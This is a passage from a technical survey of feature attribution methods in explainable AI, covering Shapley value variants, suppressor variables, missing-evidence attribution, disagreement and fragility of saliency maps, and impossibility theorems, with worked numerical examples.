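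No baseline is neutral. Sarpong and Commey mention blurred images and paraphrased sentences as alternative baselines. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, smooth areas score close to zero because blurring hardly changes them.

### Two copies of the same feature

Shapley values don't need a single baseline, but when features are correlated, the scores depend on how the software fills in the unknown ones.

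Suppose that a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ which the model ignores. Both features average 0 across all records, and both are 1 in the record to be explained. Conditional Shapley values fill in an unknown feature using only records that match the known ones. Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal, use all records, whether they match or not. The expected outputs are:

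| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, revealing $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, because $x_1$ must then be 1 as well. Revealing $x_2$ second adds nothing, so $x_2$ gets the average, 0.5, and $x_1$ gets 0.5 by the same reasoning. The interventional version gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.

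SHAP is defined with conditional expectations, and the interventional version is treated as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional version is the right definition. They distinguish between a feature in the real world, such as a patient's temperature, and the number that someone enters into the program. The two normally agree, but a user can change the number without changing the patient's temperature. To measure how one number affects the output, one should therefore fix it and draw the other inputs from their usual distribution. Janzing and colleagues also point out that conditional values violate the basic expectation that a feature scores zero if the function does not depend on it. They warned researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectations.

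Interventional values, however, depend on impossible inputs. To compute them, the software runs the model on records in which $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is, say, −1. This is harmless for $f = x_1$, but not for a second model, $g = 6x_1 - 5x_2$. Since the two features are always equal in real records, $g$ makes the same predictions as $f$ on all of them. The conditional values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, but the interventional values for $g$ are 6 and −5. These correctly describe how the formula responds to records that never occur, but training did not constrain the model's output on such records.

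Sarpong and Commey include such inputs among the common causes of failure. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal Shapley Values* that Aas and colleagues argued for conditional Shapley values because interventional ones can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated.

Each side is right about a different question. A lender's model might use only an applicant's postcode, in a city where postcodes closely follow ethnic group. If ethnic group is also listed as a feature, its interventional score is zero, which is correct because the model doesn't use it. Its conditional score is not zero, which is also correct in a way, because knowing an applicant's group helps predict the model's output. A programmer looking for a bug needs the interventional score, but that score would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats groups differently.

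### Using knowledge about causes

Neither version considers which features cause which. Frye and colleagues, as Heskes and colleagues describe their proposal, keep the conditional expectations but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They call the results asymmetric Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

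The notation $do(\cdot)$, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means that someone sets the features in $S$ to these values rather than observing them. This affects features further down the causal chain but not those further up. Heskes and colleagues call the resulting scores causal Shapley values.

In one of their examples, the season influences the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. They compare two days at 13 °C, one in winter and one in autumn. To put numbers on this, suppose the average temperature is 12 °C over the whole year, 4 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn, and each extra degree adds 100 rentals to the prediction. On both days the prediction is 100 above average, but the scores differ:

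| Shapley values | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | −400 | +500 | +150 | −50 |
| Causal, season always first | −800 | +900 | +300 | −200 |

The interventional scores are the same on both days, even though 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. In the last row, winter lowers the expected number of rentals by 800 and the mild weather raises it by 900. The middle row averages these scores with those from the reverse order, in which the season adds nothing because the temperature is already set.

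Ordinary conditional values would match the middle row, since the season influences the temperature. They go wrong when the model uses a cause and ignores its effect. If a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone, conditional values give the temperature some of the credit because a warm day suggests summer, whereas causal values give it none because heating the air would not change the season.

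Causal values still satisfy completeness, but the user has to know the causal structure. Heskes and colleagues show that users can't learn it from the data, by constructing four causal structures that produce the same distribution of features but don't all lead to the same causal attribution. They offer a version for users who know only part of the structure. If the assumed structure is wrong, the attribution will be wrong too, and users won't be able to tell from the scores.

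Fixing the order also has side effects. For example, a network might output 1 if exactly one of two random, independent features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If the user assumes that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and ½ for the second, even though the first has no influence on the second.

The causal variants measure how the prediction would respond if someone changed a feature in the world and the effects of that change followed. Conditional and interventional values measure different things, so the causal variants do not settle the dispute between them. Someone debugging the rental model would still want to know that it ignores the season, and the causal scores don't make that clear.

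### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose a doctor wants to know $z$, which is 1 if a patient has a disease and −1 if not. One instrument measures the disease together with a disturbance, $x_1 = z + d$. A second instrument measures only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$, which is unrelated to the disease. The best model, $f = x_1 - x_2$, recovers $z$ perfectly. For a patient with $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the model computes 3 − 2 = 1, and gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of +3 and $x_2$ a score of −2.

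Patients with high second readings have the disease just as often as everyone else, although a reader would probably take the −2 to mean that a high second reading is evidence against it. The second reading is useful only because it lets the model subtract the disturbance from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

The example goes back to a 2014 article by Haufe and others on linear models in brain imaging. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a more familiar one. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading of 140 is more unusual in a 30-year-old than in a 75-year-old, and a good model corrects for age. Age then gets a score even though it isn't a risk factor. Lighting and weather can play the same role in photographs.

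Changing the attribution method often changes the suppressor's score without making it zero. The following scores are for the same patient, assuming that the disease is present in half of all patients and that $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, interventional Shapley values | 3 | −2 |
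| Conditional Shapley values | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

After seeing $x_1 = 3$, the model's expected output is 0.64. Learning that $x_2 = 2$ leaves no doubt that the output is 1, so the conditional score is positive. The last row shows Pattern, a method from the 2014 article that ignores the weights and measures how each feature varies with the output. Since the output is $z$ and the suppressor $x_2$ is independent of $z$, $x_2$ scores zero.

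Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many methods on a more general version of this problem, with noise of standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the two features and a correlation $c$ between them. The best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

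With $c = 0.8$, $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 1$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the only informative feature, so keeping only the highest-scoring features would not remove it. Wilming and colleagues found that the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. A few methods give it exactly zero, including Pattern and a Shapley value variant that divides up the share of variance explained. All of these use statistics of the training data as well as the model.

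A method that looks only at the model's function cannot distinguish a feature that provides evidence from one that only cancels noise. Suppose the same function, $x_1 - x_2$, is a bank's model, where $x_1$ is an applicant's income and $x_2$ is an independent measure of debt. Now $x_2$ may be real evidence about whether the applicant will repay, in which case its score of −2 can be taken at face value. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine independent pieces of evidence in another.

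Deleting features to see whether the predictions get worse does not help either. Without the second reading, the doctor's model can only output $z + d$, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 4, so the suppressor's high score would pass this test.

How often this matters is less clear. In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many methods, including SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, failed to reject suppressors. According to the same study, the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies considerably between fields. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but their proofs concern small artificial examples.

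*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea behind Pattern to individual predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, takes the weights of a local linear approximation of the model, such as LIME's, and converts them into a description of how the features vary with the output. On artificial image tasks, PatternLocal gave less credit to uninformative features than the other methods tested.

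### Why the scores make poor advice

People often read an attribution as a list of things to change. A counterfactual explanation makes this explicit by looking for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. In the doctor's model, the patient's readings are (3, 2) and the decision changes where $x_1 = x_2$. The nearest such point is (2.5, 2.5), so the advice would be to lower the first reading and raise the second by half a unit each.

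Neither change would cure the patient. Making the second change in the real world would not even alter the prediction, because a larger disturbance raises both readings and the model subtracts one from the other. The prediction changes only if someone edits the second number in the record and leaves the first alone. Wilming and colleagues show that the smallest change always involves the suppressor when the noise in the two features is correlated. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the real outcome. They add that informative features can mislead in the same way, since treating a symptom may improve the prediction without affecting the disease.

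Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a case in which the bad advice is easy to recognize. A patient has breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. The measured blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this model 15% of patients have diabetes, and $C$ averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25.

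A patient with a glucose reading of 135 has a 66% probability of diabetes after eating 60 units of carbohydrate at breakfast, but only 0.3% after eating 100, because the larger breakfast is enough to explain the reading. In the second case, the conditional Shapley values are about +0.04 for glucose and −0.18 for breakfast. Treating the −0.18 as advice would wrongly suggest that people worried about diabetes should eat a bigger breakfast.

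Martin and Haufe trace the negative score to the fact that breakfast and diabetes both influence glucose. Among people with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to be ill, although the two are unrelated in the population as a whole. This is known as collider bias. Their remedy is to set the other features by intervention when they compute a feature's score:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

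If someone sets a patient's glucose directly, the level no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and gets a score of zero. The user has to know the causal structure, as with the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues. But Heskes and colleagues explain the model's prediction, while Martin and Haufe explain the real outcome $Y$.

The breakfast example shows a drawback of this. For the patient who ate 100 units, the predicted probability is about 15 percentage points below average. The new scores are +0.04 for glucose and 0 for breakfast, so their sum doesn't match this difference and even has the wrong sign. The scores no longer suggest that breakfast protects against diabetes, but they also don't explain why the prediction is so low. The conditional values correctly attributed the low prediction to the breakfast.

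### Whether the model uses a suppressor

One objection is that the model does use $x_2$. If the second instrument breaks and always returns zero, the predictions get worse, and an engineer who removed $x_2$ as uninformative would also make them worse. On this view, the score of −2 is faithful to the model, and the mistake is to read it as a statement about the disease. Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They write that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses, and that a developer may want to know these in order to drop the rest.

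They object that people rarely stop there. Suppose a hiring model gives a non-zero weight to an applicant's sex. It may treat sex as evidence about performance, or use it to remove a difference between men and women from another feature, such as a biased test score. A regulator would want to forbid the first use but might welcome the second. In both cases, the attribution shows that the model uses the feature, but not how.

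Wilming and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, under which a feature counts as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. This is too strict as a definition of importance. When the task is to predict whether exactly one of two features is 1, each feature alone is independent of the answer, but together they determine it. A method that followed the standard would have to score both features zero. Martin and Haufe also conclude that looking at features one at a time is not enough, so their method keeps the other features in the calculation.

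A suppressor's score therefore correctly describes what the model computes, but it can mislead someone who wants to learn about the disease. Recognizing that the score is misleading requires knowing how the measurements were produced. A radiologist who rejects a model because an irrelevant-looking region receives credit could be rejecting a sensible correction for noise.

### Evidence that is missing from the input

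A model can also rely on the absence of a feature. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that may recognize an Irish setter partly because the picture doesn't show the snout of a similar breed. A heatmap of the setter cannot highlight the missing snout.

Hesse and colleagues say that a unit in a network encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the input lowers the unit's activation. To show that networks learn to encode absences, they trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Both kinds also contained 8 to 12 pixels in other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green.

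In simplified form, that output might be $f = r - 20g$, where $r$ is the number of red and blue pixels and $g$ the number of green ones. For an image with ten red or blue pixels and no green ones, the output is 10. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give each of the ten pixels a score of 1 and every other pixel 0. These scores are complete and faithful to the formula, but a reader would conclude that the class is related to red and blue pixels, which are equally common in both classes.

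Hesse and colleagues propose explaining the same output on an image from the other class, which they call non-target attribution. If that image contains a green pixel, the pixel gets a score of −20, and the reader can see which feature the model was detecting. A baseline containing a green pixel would also reveal the effect, but the user would have to guess in advance what might be missing and where it might appear.

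They then looked for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. Some patches were random, and others came from images that activated the unit least. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating one. The pattern was similar in ResNet-50, at 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The differences were much smaller in a vision transformer, at −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. Because the random patches lowered activation only slightly in the first two networks, damage to the picture accounts for little of the drop there. The evidence that units use absences to rule out similar breeds is weaker, since it rests on looking at examples.

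An experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows what can go wrong when someone corrects a model by its attributions and overlooks absences. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign lesion in the training data and to none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these pictures learned to look for the patch. They then trained a second network with a penalty for giving the patch any credit when the answer was "benign". A third network also had a penalty for negative scores on the patch when the output to be explained was "malignant". The table gives the share of new pictures that each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs:

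| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Benign, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 0% | 4% |
| Penalty on "benign" scores | 88% | 17% | 66% |
| Penalty on both | 88% | 43% | 74% |

The second network misses the cancer in 83% of cases when a malignant lesion has a patch next to it, although it looks largely repaired when tested only on pictures without patches. It no longer treats a patch as evidence for "benign", but it still treats the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant", which the ordinary heatmap for a benign prediction would not have revealed. The second penalty helps, but the network still misses more than half of the malignant lesions with patches, so Hesse and colleagues' claim that it "successfully removes the bias" is too strong.

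Checking for absences also takes more computation, roughly twice as much in the skin experiment, and the amount grows with the number of classes. Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score on an image from another class can be noise, so they check such scores by adding the suspected object to the input and measuring whether the activation falls.

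## Conflicting attributions and what has been proved about them

Two attribution methods often rank the features differently for the same prediction. In the investment example, the gradient ranked the second investment above the first, and gradient times input ranked it below. That model had two features and a known formula, so the reason for the disagreement was easy to find. With a neural network, the analyst has to decide which ranking to use, if any.

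### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used attribution methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order or with what sign, but not when only the numbers differed, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. One had seen a loan denial where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against.

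Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two attributions $a$ and $b$ have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(a, b) = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(a) \cap \text{top}_k(b)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Other measures compare the signs of the attributions or the order of all the features.

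They applied these measures to six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values with Lundberg and Lee's regression) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input). In one test, a neural network used seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants to predict the risk category assigned by COMPAS, a commercial program. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. This split matches the difference between measuring slopes and measuring contributions against a baseline. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.

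Feature agreement on this dataset looked better, but the measure can't fall below 0.6 here, because two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. Lists picked at random would average 0.71. The methods could disagree more when the network sorted news articles by topic and each word was a feature. In that case, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

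For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. The agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that either is correct, because both switch regions off at random and fit a linear model to the results.

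Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting attributions to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. People chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7% of those that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the attribution fit their intuition, which is a matter of plausibility. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed practitioners either using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing how to resolve disagreements, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two would have measured faithfulness.

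One response is to train the model so that attribution methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement a parameter that developers can control. This reduces confusion for users, but agreement alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since two copies of an edge detector would agree about any photograph regardless of how the model works.

### Small changes that rearrange a map

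A single method can also give conflicting attributions for two inputs that look the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The network's predictions stayed the same and its confidence barely changed, but the saliency maps changed drastically. For a photograph of a truck, the highest scores moved to a cloud above it.

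Random noise also changed which pixels scored highest. Ghorbani and colleagues made every pixel in 512 ImageNet photographs brighter or darker at random, by 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, whether the scores came from the gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. But the maps kept their overall shape, so a reader would notice less change than this figure suggests. Changes designed to disturb the maps altered them much more, although integrated gradients was the least affected method.

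Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could even choose the new map in advance. They made a photograph of a dog produce the saliency map of a cat, and another photograph produce a map that read "this explanation was manipulated". This worked for all six methods they tried, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The predicted class always stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

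They explain this by the curvature of the model's output surface. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but changes the gradient's direction.

The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ is a simple example. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Its contour lines have a right-angled corner wherever $x_1 = x_2$, and the two inputs below lie on either side of one:

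| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Shapley values, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Changing each feature by 0.01 shifts all the credit from one to the other under both the gradient and integrated gradients. The Shapley values hardly change, because they also depend on the effect each feature would have alone. The problem is worse for images, because tiny changes to many thousands of pixels can add up to a large effect on the gradient.

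Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU given by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$. If $p$ and $q$ are nearby inputs with the same output and $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \;\leq\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, q) \;\leq\; \beta\, C\; d(p, q),$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its greatest curvature, and $C$ depends on the weights. A large $\beta$ makes softplus nearly as sharp as ReLU, and a small one rounds off the corners. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest computing the attribution on a copy of the network with a small $\beta$. In the example, $\beta = 1$ changes the two gradients to about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). In their experiments, this smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs. Smoothed maps were also harder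 to manipulate, though not impossible.

However, the smoothed map describes the rounded copy, not the network that made the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the original gradient is correct. It measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that sensitivity does differ. A tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the maximum at (1.00, 0.99) but has no effect at (0.99, 1.00).

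### Who gets to choose the explanation

Disagreement between attribution methods is a nuisance to developers, but it lets someone with something to hide pick the explanation that suits them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan. The bank would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest. It can choose the attribution method, the method's settings, the model and the reference data that represent a typical applicant, all without falsifying anything.

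Suppose a bank's credit score is an applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros plus twice the number of years at the current address. An applicant with an income of 30 and two years at the address scores 34. The bank reports interventional Shapley values, which for this linear model are the weight times the difference from the average:

| Reference data | Average income | Average years | Score for income | Score for address |
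|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 3 | −20 | −2 |
| Applicants from the same region | 31 | 12 | −1 | −20 |

Both rows are correct, and a bank that wanted to avoid discussing income could choose the second. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect on an artificial dataset with two population groups. Comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

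Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of the test cases, but their Shapley values could differ considerably even where the predictions agreed. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that the choice of distance measure between data points can change the explanations even when performance stays similar. It recommends that researchers state this choice when they report on a model.

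Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator couldn't remove the bank's discretion even by inspecting everything, because an examiner with the source code and training data would still have no standard for calling one reasonable attribution correct and another incorrect. They add that checking an explanation requires running the model, and an examiner who can run the model might as well test its decisions directly. This is convincing for an examiner who wants to know whether the bank treats two groups differently, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant, who usually can't run the bank's model. A rule that fixed the method and the reference data in advance would give applicants some protection, but the bank could still choose among equally accurate models.

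### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a whole family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The limit concerns using an attribution to infer how the output would respond if a feature changed somewhat from its present value. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital might ask whether its classifier responds to a tag on the X-ray.

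The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour of interest near the present value of the feature, the class contains models that behave that way there and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

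The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes that the user has in mind, which an all-black image normally does.

Suppose a test reads the attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The test can be any rule at all, and it may use chance. Its specificity is its probability of a correct answer when the output rises, taking the worst case among all such models. Its sensitivity is the same for models whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

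$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "falls" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both methods ignore the model, yet no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity. In this sense, the attribution is "no better than random guessing".

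A pair of models with one feature shows why:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

The models $f$ and $g$ both output 1 at $x = 1$ and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But the slope of $f$ at $x = 1$ is +1, while the slope of $g$ is $4 - 6 = -2$, so a small increase in the feature raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. A person who sees only the score has to treat both models alike. If they answer "rises" with probability $p$, they are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$, and these two probabilities add up to 1.

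A feature can also get different scores in two models that behave identically near the input. Let $h(x) = x$ for $x \geq 0.5$ and $h(x) = 5 - 9x$ below that. Around $x = 1$, $h$ equals $f$, but $h(0) = 5$, so the feature's score is $1 - 5 = -4$, even though increasing the feature from 1 would raise the output.

The general proof uses the same idea. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models that depend on a single feature $j$, for which completeness and linearity force the score to be

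$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where $X_j$ is drawn from the baseline. The behaviour near the input settles the first term. The second term also depends on the function's values far away, and a rich class of models allows these to be anything. So for any two behaviours near the input, there is a model with each behaviour such that both models get the same score.

The gradient depends only on how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes it can fail, as it did in the first section for a network whose output had leveled off.

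They also describe a result by Fokkema and others that connects this problem with the unstable maps. Near a decision boundary, an attribution method whose output changes only gradually with the input can fail to show people how to get a different decision. In the example of the maximum, increasing $x_1$ helps on one side of the corner and increasing $x_2$ helps on the other. An attribution that changed smoothly across the corner would blur this difference, so stability is not always an advantage.

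### From the worst case to ordinary models

A guarantee for every model in a rich class is a strong requirement. Trained networks might rarely resemble $g$ or $h$, in which case attributions might work well in practice despite the theorem.

Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with a family of very simple models, such as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is $x = 1$, and the baseline values average 0 and have a mean square of 0.75. The attribution is then $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only if $a > 4$, whereas the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive if $a > 0.5$. The signs conflict for 31% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove an error rate of at least a quarter for baselines of this kind. If the baseline is instead the single value 0.87, which is close to the input, the signs conflict for only about 1% of the models,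 because the attribution is then close to a measurement of the local slope.

They also ran experiments on five tables of data, including credit applications and chess positions, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. To find the right answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether one could tell from the attributions which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

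SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient method, SmoothGrad and LIME were much better than guessing for some tasks and no better for others. On image data, no method clearly beat guessing.

These results are less damning than they look, partly because the direction test treated a high score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. That assumption fails even for the investment model, where the first investment had a Shapley value of −210 but a slope of +1.05. Dividing −210 by the difference from the average, −200, recovers the slope. Integrated gradients did better in the experiments when the baseline was the smallest value of every feature, which fits this explanation because the difference from such a baseline is never negative.

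Bilodeau and colleagues point out that other researchers use the sign in this way, so the experiments show what happens under a common practice, but not how much a more careful reading could recover. The image results for SHAP are also hard to interpret because the software blocked out groups of pixels, while the right answers concerned single pixels.

### Asking the model directly

The same paper has a positive result for people who can run the model as often as they like and who state exactly what they want to know. Suppose the task is to find out whether the output depends on one feature within a distance $\delta$ above its present value. The user picks $n$ random values in this range, runs the model on each, and reports a dependence if the output changes. If there is no dependence, this procedure never reports one. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range,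 and never by more than $L$ per unit, the procedure detects it with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The fraction comes from the limit on the slope. An output that reaches $\varepsilon$ can't drop back at once, so it stays changed over a stretch of about $2\varepsilon/L$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of landing in that stretch, and five queries have a 92% chance of revealing the dependence.

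The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. This again assumes $L = 1$, and a real network may be much steeper. With $L = 100$, a single feature needs about 575 queries, and ten features together would need more than any computer could run.

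Many practical questions don't require such a search. A hospital that wants to know how a classifier's output changes without the hospital's tag on an X-ray can paint over the tag in a few hundred images and run the classifier again. The result applies only to that replacement, and the painted patch may itself disturb the network.

### When the deciding feature scores zero

A separate criticism starts from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero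 while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. These are exact Shapley values, so better approximations would not help. Marques-Silva gives a simple form of the argument in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023).

Their examples are small classifiers that fit in a table. A cut-down version with two features predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up:

| Honours student | Urban household | Predicted activities |
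|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 4 |

The model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban household. Honours status alone guarantees this prediction, so it is relevant and the household is not. If all four kinds of student are equally common, the expected output is 1.5 when nothing is known, 1 when only honours status is known, 0.5 when only the household is known, and 1 when both are known. Revealing honours status first lowers the expectation by 0.5, and revealing it second raises it by 0.5, so its Shapley value is zero. Revealing the household first lowers the expectation by 1, and revealing it second leaves it unchanged, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

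A reader who wants to know why the model predicted 1 would get exactly the wrong idea from these scores. But the scores do reflect averages. Honours students take up fewer activities than the average student and more than the average urban student, and the two differences cancel out. The example also depends on the outputs being amounts. If 0, 1 and 4 were code numbers for three different diseases, neither their averages nor the scores would make sense.

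One repair keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. Let $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction, and $v(S) = 0$ if they are not. In the example, honours status then scores 1 and the household scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores zero with this value function. If adding it made an insufficient set sufficient, it would belong to a minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and so it would be relevant. A relevant feature always gets a positive score, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set and adding a feature never lowers $v$. The group's later papers on the problem include *Towards trustable SHAP scores* and *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, both listed in *The Explanation Game* (2025).

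The repaired scores also have drawbacks. A set of features that preserves the prediction in 99.9% of cases gets the same value as one that never preserves it. In a photograph, guaranteeing the prediction whatever the other pixels are may require fixing nearly every pixel, in which case almost every pixel counts as relevant. Like interventional Shapley values, the scores also depend on inputs that never occur.

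It is unclear how often ordinary Shapley values go wrong in this way in large models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) explains that the first evidence came from checking every possible function of a few features, which is not feasible for many more features.

### What the theorems leave standing

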